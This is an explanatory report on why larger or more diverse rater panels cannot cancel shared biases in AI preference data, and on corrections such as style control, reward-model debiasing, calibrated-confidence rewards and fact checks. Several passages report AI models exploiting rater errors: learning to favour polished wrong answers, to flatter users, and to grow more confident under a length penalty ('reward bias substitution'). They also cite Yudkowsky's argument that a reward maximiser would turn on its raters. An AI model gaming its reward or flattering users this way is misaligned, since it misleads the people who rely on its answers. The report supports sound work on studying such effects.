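A panel cannot cancel a bias that its members share, however many people it has. Adding raters removes random mistakes and personal quirks from the average, which leaves the true difference in quality between the answers plus the shared bias. When the bias favours the worse answer and is larger than the difference in quality, a bigger panel picks the worse answer more reliably. Diversity helps against biases that differ between people, including some kinds of flattery. Other voting rules can let an informed minority overrule a misled majority, but they also reject good answers or depend on raters knowing how others will vote.

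### Averaging the scores

Averaging the score equation over n raters gives

s̄(a) = q(a) + (w + d̄) · p(a) + ē(a),

where d̄ is the average of the raters' personal deviations and ē(a) is the average of their noise. If the developer draws raters independently from the population, the typical size of both terms shrinks with the square root of n. A panel of 100 has a tenth of one rater's random error, and a panel of 10,000 has a hundredth. The shared weight w appears in every rater's score, so its average is still w.

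Suppose an error makes a polished answer 1 point worse than its plain rival, and raters on average add 1.2 points for the polish. The average rater then puts the wrong answer 0.2 points ahead. Individual judgements of the difference vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.28 points. This could come from a spread of 0.8 in how much people reward polish and a spread of 1 in their noise, since √(0.8² + 1²) ≈ 1.28. If the judgements follow a normal distribution, the mean of n raters favours the wrong answer with probability

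Φ(0.2 · √n / 1.28).

The table compares this case with one in which raters add only 0.8 points for polish, so the average rater scores the right answer 0.2 points higher.

| Raters | Wrong answer wins, polish adds 1.2 | Wrong answer wins, polish adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 94% | 6% |
| 10,000 | practically always | practically never |

A large panel is nearly always right if the credit for polish is less than the 1-point penalty for the error, and nearly always wrong if it is more. A single rater is not much better than a coin toss in either case.

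If new raters like polish as much on average as the existing ones, a more varied panel still chooses the wrong answer, but it takes more raters to do so as reliably. When the spread in personal liking for polish rises from 0.8 to 2 points, 100 raters choose the wrong answer 81% of the time instead of 94%, but 10,000 raters still choose it practically always.

Recruiting from a group with a weaker bias can reduce the panel's bias. If half of the panel came from people who add only 0.6 points for polish, its average bonus for polish would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 points and the right answer would win. But the developer has to find such a group. In PRISM, an estimated nine in ten participants rewarded length, and demographic details did not help to predict people's choices.

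Developers often collect only one vote per comparison, so the reward model averages across raters during training. More votes help it estimate more precisely how much raters favor polish, but the reward still includes that preference.

### What the diversity prediction theorem promises

One well-known result seems to promise more. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007), who studies complex systems, presents the diversity prediction theorem:

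collective error = average individual error − prediction diversity.

Collective error is the squared error of the group's average estimate. Average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and prediction diversity is the variance of their estimates.

Page illustrates it with seven forecasts of the order in which American football teams would pick twelve players in 2005. The forecasters' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235, with an average of 137.3. The diversity of their forecasts was 102.9, so the error of the averaged forecast was 137.3 − 102.9 = 34.4, less than half the best forecaster's error. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability.

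The theorem holds for biased raters too. In the example above, the true difference between the polished answer and the plain one is −1, and a very large panel estimates it at +0.2, so the collective error is 1.2² = 1.44. This equals the average individual error, 3.08, minus the variance of individual judgements, 1.64. The panel's estimate is much better than a typical rater's, but the panel still prefers the polished answer, which is the worse one.

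Raising diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the collective error, because diversity and the average individual error are not independent. When the spread in personal liking for polish rises to 2 points, diversity rises from 1.64 to 5, but the average individual error rises from 3.08 to 6.44, so the collective error is still 1.44. Romaniega (2023) likewise argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem.

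*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it would hold even if someone treated the brightness of fireflies as estimates of a share price. It also depends on squaring the errors. In the post's example, students have all missed an answer in the same direction, and their professor deducts the square root of each miss from their grades. If two students miss by 1 and 9, they lose 1 and 3 points, an average of 2. If both instead hand in the average of their estimates, each misses by 5 and loses about 2.24 points, so averaging their estimates raises the average deduction.

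Squared error can also be misleading when the task is to choose between two answers, because only their ranking matters. In the example above, a single rater ranks them correctly 44% of the time. The mean of 100 raters does so only 6% of the time, even though its squared error is smaller.

Page also argues that a diverse team can solve problems better than a team of the best individuals. One condition is that whenever the team is stuck on an imperfect solution, some member can improve it. The others can then build on the improvement. Raters usually work alone, so one who notices that a cake pan is the wrong size can't show the others. Page also distinguishes differences in how people think from differences in identity, such as race or age, and advises organisations to seek the kind of diversity relevant to the task. The two often go together, but raters of ten nationalities who all judge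 accuracy by how thorough an answer looks have little relevant diversity.

### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

When raters vote for an answer instead of scoring it, the classic result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that their votes are independent. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

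P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time.

By the same formula, a larger panel is less likely to be right when p is below one half. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority in a panel of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and the majority in a panel of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time.

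In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to judge whether works of art were worth more than $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so it was reasonable for each of them to guess low, but the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

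Raters may be right more often than not across all questions, yet wrong more often than not about polished answers with hidden errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that allows for this. The theorem assumes that votes are independent only once we fix their common causes, such as the evidence that all voters see, and some of those causes may be misleading. It also assumes that voters are good judges at least as often as they are equally bad ones. For example, there must be at least as many questions that voters have a 60% chance of getting right as questions that they have a 40% chance of getting right.

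Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time on four fifths of the questions. On the remaining fifth, a polished answer hides an error, and each rater is right 40% of the time.

| Raters | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Condorcet's theorem predicts near-perfect accuracy for a large panel whose members are each right 56% of the time. This panel never exceeds 80%, the share of questions that don't mislead it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups". The table shows that adding raters makes a developer's data more accurate overall, but the remaining errors concentrate in the cases where polish misleads people.

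### When raters err together

Keeping raters apart does not make their votes independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes are still correlated when they have a common cause. When people rate AI answers, the answer can be that cause, because the same confident wording can mislead many raters who have never met.

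According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's review, Ladha modelled votes with correlations between pairs of voters in 1992 and, in 1995, gave conditions under which majorities decide better when votes are more independent. With more independence, one voter's correct vote is more likely to offset another's mistake.

The formula for the effective number of independent votes, which showed earlier how little a panel of AI judges gains from its size, applies to people too. If 1,000 raters' errors have an average correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as

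1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) ≈ 5

independent raters. Another 1,000 raters would add almost nothing.

The correlation between human raters is hard to establish. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten people who judged how pairs of sentences relate were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the AI judges' average of 0.39. But the paper treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, so if most of them made the same mistake, anyone who avoided it was counted as wrong. The estimate therefore does not capture any bias that most people share. The task also did not involve judging chatbot answers.

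A low correlation is not enough to make a panel safe either. In the table above, the correlation between two raters' errors over all questions is only about 0.03, yet a very large panel gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong. The correlation measures how much errors cluster, but not whether they make the majority wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation where each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If a common cause makes raters less accurate but leaves them right more than half the time, adding raters still improves the panel, but more slowly.

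Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority will be. In their experiments with AI judges, errors that most judges shared raised the measured correlation, but errors confined to a smaller group could lower that correlation while making the majority less reliable.

Unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right. When all nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *JABER* (2026), a method for controlling the quality of data labels, therefore tracks two possible explanations for agreement as judgements come in, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias.

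### The argument against diversity-based safeguards

These results support an argument that recruiting diverse raters cannot protect AI training from polished errors:

1. A diversity-based safeguard prevents errors in ratings by letting different people's mistakes offset one another.
2. Pooling offsets only the part of those mistakes that varies between people.
3. People of different backgrounds give polish more credit than it deserves, mostly in the same direction.
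4. For some pairs of answers, this undeserved credit is larger than the penalty raters give for an error.
5. Training on the ratings makes answers of that kind more common.

If all five premises are true, a larger and more varied panel will keep choosing the wrong answer in such pairs, and training will produce more such answers.

Premise 1 describes only one purpose of diversity, and premise 2 follows from the averaging above. For premise 3, there is good evidence that raters share a preference for longer answers, but weaker evidence that the preference is undeserved. Few studies have compared raters' preference for a confident tone across countries. Premise 4 has direct support from Wu and Aji's study, in which crowd workers ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones. It is also plausible wherever raters miss the error, because they can't penalize a mistake they don't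 notice. How often this happens in current preference data is unknown.

Premise 5 matters because jury theorems treat the mix of questions as fixed. If training raised the share of misleading cases from 20% to 40%, a very large panel's accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, even if the raters stayed the same. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that training can have this kind of effect when the reward hardly reflects the truth, but it doesn't show that training normally does so.

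Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a general version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict their feedback accurately must therefore learn to predict these errors too, including when raters will give a bad answer a high score. A more diverse panel doesn't remove these errors if everyone makes them.

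Yudkowsky then concludes that a system that perfectly maximised such rewards would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion depends on further claims about very powerful AI, and studies of length and tone neither support nor refute it. The more modest claim that errors are regular also gives some reason for hope, because a developer who can measure a predictable error may be able to correct for it. Errors that follow no pattern are much harder to correct.

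### Diversity that represents values

Many people who call for diverse raters are not trying to cancel factual errors, so the argument does not apply to them. *Bridging the Gap* recommends a varied group for general questions of preference, so that a model is not fitted to whichever demographic groups are easiest to recruit. The same survey warns that raters can all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken, which is compatible with that recommendation. If a developer wants to know whether people find a joke offensive, the raters' reactions are what the developer needs to measure, and leaving out half the population distorts the result. On a factual question, such as the boiling point of bromine, the raters' answers are only evidence of the fact the developer wants to know.

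Trouble starts when someone takes a panel's representativeness as a sign that its factual judgements are reliable.

### Flattery as a contrast case

A mixed panel can also cancel biases that point in opposite directions. For example, if an answer wrongly blames one political party for a recession, all raters might take off 1 point for the error, while the party's opponents add 1.2 points because the answer suits their opinions and its supporters take off another 1.2. In an evenly split panel, the political effects cancel, and the answer averages 1 point less than an otherwise equal correct answer. With a noise spread of 1 point, a randomly chosen rater would prefer the wrong answer about 30% of the time, but it would almost never have the higher mean score across 100 raters. More than about 92% of the panel would have to oppose the party for the wrong answer to have the higher average score.

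Headings and confident wording flatter no group at another's expense, so there is no comparable opposition to them.

However, this protection fails if every rater judges answers to their own messages. The party's supporters and opponents would each reward answers that agree with their own views. Training on such data could teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. A more varied panel would not prevent this, because its members would still share a liking for agreement with themselves. To cancel flattery, the panel needs to include people other than the person being flattered.

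Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much raters in three datasets favour answers that agree with the user. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to grade how far each answer validated the user's claims. The datasets were Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers chose between answers while imagining that they had written the requests. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

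| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, the preference for agreement was modest, and some of it was justified, since valid claims deserve agreement. The most worrying result is that Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured responses that validated invalid moral and personal claims. Raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured correction instead.

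Ties explain part of the overall difference, because the two answers were equally agreeable in about 70% of Community Alignment's comparisons. But even when the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one less often in Community Alignment (52% of the time) than in the other two datasets (about 59%).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools of raters may better capture people's dislike of inappropriate validation. Their comparison is consistent with this, but it can't separate the effect of the rater pool from other causes, because the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, while a participant in a study of values may judge more deliberately. A better test would have one-sided and mixed panels rate the same answers under the same instructions.

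If a developer knows that a bias belongs mainly to one group, it can give more weight to support from outside that group, rather than just mixing raters. Hossain and colleagues tried this with AI judges. They ranked each verdict by how many of its supporters came from outside the group prone to the error, and kept only the highest-ranked verdicts. This method suited errors confined to one group, but another method worked better when most judges shared the error. Similarly, if nearly all human raters favour polish, there are few others whose support could be given more weight.

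### Letting a minority object

Even when most of a panel is wrong, some members may know the right answer. In the averaging example, about 40% of raters would prefer the correct answer if we removed the noise from their judgements, but they are outvoted under majority rule.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a large gap of this kind among 15 AI models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% exaggerates how much the group knew, since a model can be right by luck. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A useful rule therefore has to distinguish people who know the answer from those who just happen to disagree with the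 majority.

The simplest way to give a minority more power is a veto, under which the panel rejects an answer if any rater reports an error. Suppose that each rater has a 5% chance of spotting a particular error. This is pessimistic but not absurd, given that Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters caught at most 9% of the assertive answers that contained a false statement. If 60 raters check independently, the chance that at least one of them spots the error is

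1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A majority vote would almost never catch it. But raters also report errors that are not there. If each rater wrongly objects to a good answer 2% of the time, the panel rejects

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

of good answers. Requiring more than one objection reduces the false alarms but also lets more errors through.

| Objections needed to reject | Wrong answers caught | Good answers rejected |
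|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 34% |
| 3 | 58% | 12% |

Whether a veto is worth using depends on how much it matters to lose an answer. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong at first. If any one of 60 raters can veto an answer, only about 4% of the remaining answers are wrong, but the developer has thrown away three quarters of all answers. A developer might accept that loss because chatbots can write new answers cheaply, although 60 judgements for each answer would be expensive. The developer could waste less by checking the answers that raters object to instead of discarding them, but the checkers would have to examine the same three quarters of answers, most of them good.

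The figures also depend on the assumption that raters spot errors independently. If only people with medical training can recognise a dangerous dose, a panel of 60 people who all lack that training may miss it every time. Raters can also share false alarms. Many may object to a true but surprising claim and none to a familiar falsehood, so a veto could favour answers that merely sound conventional.

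### Asking raters what others will choose

Prelec and colleagues propose asking each person for an answer and a prediction of what share of the others will choose each option. Their rule selects the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. "No" got more votes than people had predicted on average, so the rule correctly selected it.

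The rule works because people's votes depend partly on the truth. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these rates, but not which case is real, will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the predictions, so the answer is no. Confidence ratings cannot replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions with different right answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence levels.

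They also prove that, with ideal respondents and a large enough sample, the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence. Ideal respondents share the same background knowledge, know how people would vote in each possible case, and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

Real people do not meet these conditions exactly, but the rule still helped. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. For art, it lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%, which partly offset the panel's excessive caution.

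Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, so its participants may have been the most similar to AI raters. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of its questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. Predictions near an even split bring the rule's result closer to a majority vote. Either the participants or the questions could explain why this study had more of them.

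For a polished wrong answer, the outcome depends on whether the raters who see the error realise that others will miss it. Suppose that 56% of raters choose the wrong answer and predict that 70% of the panel will agree with them. If the other 44% realise that the polish will fool people, they might predict that 65% will choose the wrong answer. The average prediction is then

0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 65% ≈ 68%.

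The wrong answer gets only 56% of the vote, so the rule selects the right one. But if the 44% who answered correctly assume that most people will notice the error as they did, they might predict that 30% will choose the wrong answer. The average prediction then falls to about 52%, which makes the wrong answer surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

The rule can work with a much smaller minority, but the margin becomes thin. Suppose that 9% of raters notice an error in a polished answer and predict that 90% of the panel will choose it anyway, while the rest predict 95%. The average prediction is about 94.6% and the actual vote is 91%, so the right answer wins with only 9% of the votes. A random panel of 100 would contain too few informed raters for the right answer to win about one time in ten. This sensitivity can also make the rule reject a right answer, for example if people expect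 95% of the panel to choose it but careless raters reduce its share to 94%.

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can go beyond the evidence and competence of the people who answer. If a false claim appears in every source the raters know, the best conclusion from their evidence is false. If raters would choose a polished answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, their votes don't indicate whether it is right. Accurate predictions would then match the votes, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

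## What reduces these biases or corrects for them?

A bias that nearly all raters share is consistent, so developers can estimate and subtract it. On Chatbot Arena, adjusting the rankings for length and formatting moved one model down twelve places. Corrections to reward models have weakened several biases, but results are mixed, and one length penalty made a model less accurate. Checking facts directly is more promising than removing stylistic polish, but it works only for claims that someone can check.

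If quality and polish vary independently, the extended score equation gives the gain in quality from training as β · k · V(q), which does not include w, the weight on polish. Cutting w to zero would therefore make answers plainer but no more accurate. Raising k, the fraction of real differences in quality that the reward reflects, from 0.2 to 1 would make the gain five times as large. Cutting w improves quality if polished answers tend to be worse, and reduces it if they tend to be better.

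### Adjusting a ranking for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, had been ranking models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(m(A) − m(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

- m(A) and m(B) are the strengths of the two models.
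- z₁, z₂ and so on are the differences between the answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.
- γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the weights of those features. A regression estimates them from the votes, together with the models' strengths.

The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. The regression can separate these from the effects of style because the same model writes answers of different lengths. It attributes a model's wins largely to length if they come mostly when the model writes more than its opponent, and to the model's strength if it wins just as often when it writes less.

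The difference in length is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales to make the features comparable. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for more in short answers. The formula gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answers are longer by one rescaled unit each time. A 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.20. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves −0.05, so A would win about 49% of votes if the answers were equally long, and B would move ahead of A in the ranking.

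The weights for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher weight included some of the effect of length.

The table shows how the adjustment changed the ranks of five models, overall and on difficult requests. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to tell apart.

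| Model | Overall, before and after | Difficult requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

Two of the models that fell furthest were small, cheap ones whose high rankings had puzzled people. The top model kept its place, so a wordy style did not explain its success.

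In April 2025, LMArena extended the method to emotional tone. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the formula also included length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the weight for emojis was almost zero. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and the special arena version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena called that version of Maverick "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

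Neither adjustment measures how confidently an answer states its claims. A model therefore keeps any votes it wins by stating mistakes confidently, except where confidence correlates with length, formatting or a cheerful tone.

### When the adjustment takes off too much

In style control, the weight for length captures everything that tends to come with extra words, including useful content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right. Style control attributes the votes such an answer wins to its length.

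If half of the 0.249 length coefficient reflects better content, a model whose answers are one unit longer than its rival's, and otherwise equal, should win 53% of votes. The adjustment instead rates the two models as equal. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposed randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

The right correction may also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on AI search tools differently from votes on ordinary chats. It left the search ranking unadjusted while it studied the difference. (LMArena has since shortened its name to Arena.)

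### Correcting the reward model

Style control adjusts a ranking but leaves the votes behind it unchanged, so a reward model trained on those votes would still learn to favour longer answers. The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a more selective method, ODIN, which splits the reward into one part for quality and another for length, and uses only the quality part in training.

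These methods can also overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier corrections for length often made reward models more accurate when the better answer was shorter, but less accurate when it was longer. The paper's own method, which corrects the reward model while it scores answers, improved accuracy in both cases for two reward models.

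An average can hide this problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to a set of general requests, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot's training depends on comparisons between answers to the same request. In those comparisons, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. On a set of mathematics problems, all five reward models tested still favoured longer answers. Using one of the corrected models to choose the best of several solutions lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

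Another approach changes the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People then compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. On average, reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs.

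The training data favoured these features to some extent. When only one of two answers contained a list, the people who supplied the data chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured the features more than people did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people on the rewritten pairs.

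To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, added it to the losing answer and trained the reward model to keep preferring the winner. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, as the next table shows.

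| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method trains the reward model to penalise a feature whether or not the model overvalued it before. The reward models had already matched people's preferences for lists, so the extra training made them value lists less than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the reward models with what most people preferred, so a bias that most people share would count as correct. Their method can stop a reward model from exaggerating human biases, but the results do not show whether the retrained model favours accurate answers more often.

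Ties avoid teaching a dislike of style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style, and let chance decide which one the data records as the winner. If a model scores one of them d points higher, its average error on the pair is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

This error is 1.13 when d is 2 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when d is 0. Training can therefore reduce the error only by moving the model toward scoring the two styles equally. A tie where the scores are already equal teaches the model nothing, so Moya and colleagues suggest using the ties with the largest score gaps. In their experiments, ties chosen this way reduced reliance on style about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

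According to their analysis, collecting more ratings of the usual kind doesn't help. A model learns to rely on polish either because polished answers win more often or because polish tends to accompany real quality, and both patterns remain in the data however many comparisons a developer adds. Ties, or pairs of equally good answers, are hard to make because removing a list or a paragraph from an answer may also make it less useful.

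Averaging several reward models is a weaker remedy. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* cites research in which averaging reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but did not end it, because the models often shared the same errors. Panels of human raters have the same limitation, since raters also share biases.

### Rewarding honest confidence

For confident tone, a developer can reward a model for stating how sure it is and being right about that. The model gives an answer and a probability c that the answer is correct. Let y be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. One suitable reward is

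y + 1 − (y − c)².

The first term rewards correct answers, and the rest rewards accurate confidence. The average confidence reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.76 points on average from the confidence part, while 95% earns 0.64. Human raters could easily reverse that order, because they tend to rate bolder statements higher.

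The first term is necessary because without it, a model could earn full marks by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Users also have to see and understand the stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' earlier experiment is encouraging because people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But this kind of reward requires known answers, so a developer cannot apply it directly to most advice or open-ended writing. Developers would need to test separately whether the habit carries over from quiz questions to such requests.

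### Asking about facts separately

A developer can also ask raters whether each answer is correct before asking which one they prefer. This makes the preference easier to interpret, but it doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who were asked specifically to look for errors still missed most of the false statements in assertive answers. Wu and Aji scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of combining them in one verdict. This improved AI judges' assessments of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers'.

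Arena therefore uses AI to judge factual accuracy. Its system splits each answer into claims, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win. A Bradley-Terry formula then ranks the models on both human votes and factual comparisons, with the factual comparisons counting for 25% by default. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model does not lose factual points for admitting ignorance. As of July 2026, visitors had to turn on this ranking themselves, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

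Arena has checked over 2 million claims in this way. In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%), though the real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Models that did well with voters were only slightly more likely to do well on facts, so the fact checks add information that votes mostly lack. Most of the models that voters liked best fell relative to others as facts counted for more.

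This method measures errors directly, so nobody has to list every stylistic feature that might hide them. But about a quarter of ordinary comparisons contained no claim that the agents could check on the web. Averaging could also reward padding. An answer with three true claims and one false one scores 75%, and adding six true but trivial claims would raise its score to 90% without correcting the mistake. The method also wouldn't catch an answer that misleads with accurate but selective facts, as some of the conspiracy arguments did.

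### Giving people a way to check

Verification tools can make people more sceptical, if they use them. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* by giving 477 people a chatbot presented as a health assistant, which made false claims such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry describes four versions of the chatbot. One had no verification feature, and another showed a small icon warning of possible errors. The third had a button that let people check whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth made them click such a button before they could continue.

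The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. The compulsory button is a better model for rating work, because a developer can require raters to open the evidence before they vote.

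Liao and Sundar's results seem to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' experiments, in which people who did 20 minutes of online research were no more accurate than the AI they were checking. One possible reason is that Liao and Sundar's participants were given evidence about the claim, whereas Recchia and colleagues' had to find and interpret it themselves. The claims also differed in difficulty, since the idea that ginger cures cancer is much easier to refute than a subtle mistake about contract law.

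Sources help only if raters read them. As the votes on Search Arena suggest, a long row of links may impress people in itself.

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward correctness instead of human ratings. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when trained this way. Giving judges better evidence may also help, and it probably contributed to the 23-point gain in accuracy when Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task.

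### When one correction creates another problem

Except for direct checks of correctness, these methods correct only for the features that someone thought to measure. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to its formula after finding that some voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. A missing term makes a ranking somewhat inaccurate, but when a correction is used in training, the model can learn to rely more on whatever features the correction leaves out.

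Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced an apparent case of it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to score well with a reward model. They did four runs with no length penalty and four at each of two penalty levels. Without a penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the chance that it would state more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

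One likely reason a length penalty makes answers more confident is that expressing doubt takes words. "It may be Canberra, but I am not certain" is longer than "Canberra", so the penalty favours the second. Lamparth and colleagues note that reward models also tend to score confident answers highly. Cutting the hedge therefore reduces the penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score.

The penalty did harm in this experiment, but overconfidence may not have caused all of it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out or recall the facts, although its scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the penalty might have harmed a larger one less.

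A length penalty could also lead a model to replace length with flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty might favour taking the writer's side. In the training experiment, however, the model did not become measurably more likely to give in to users.

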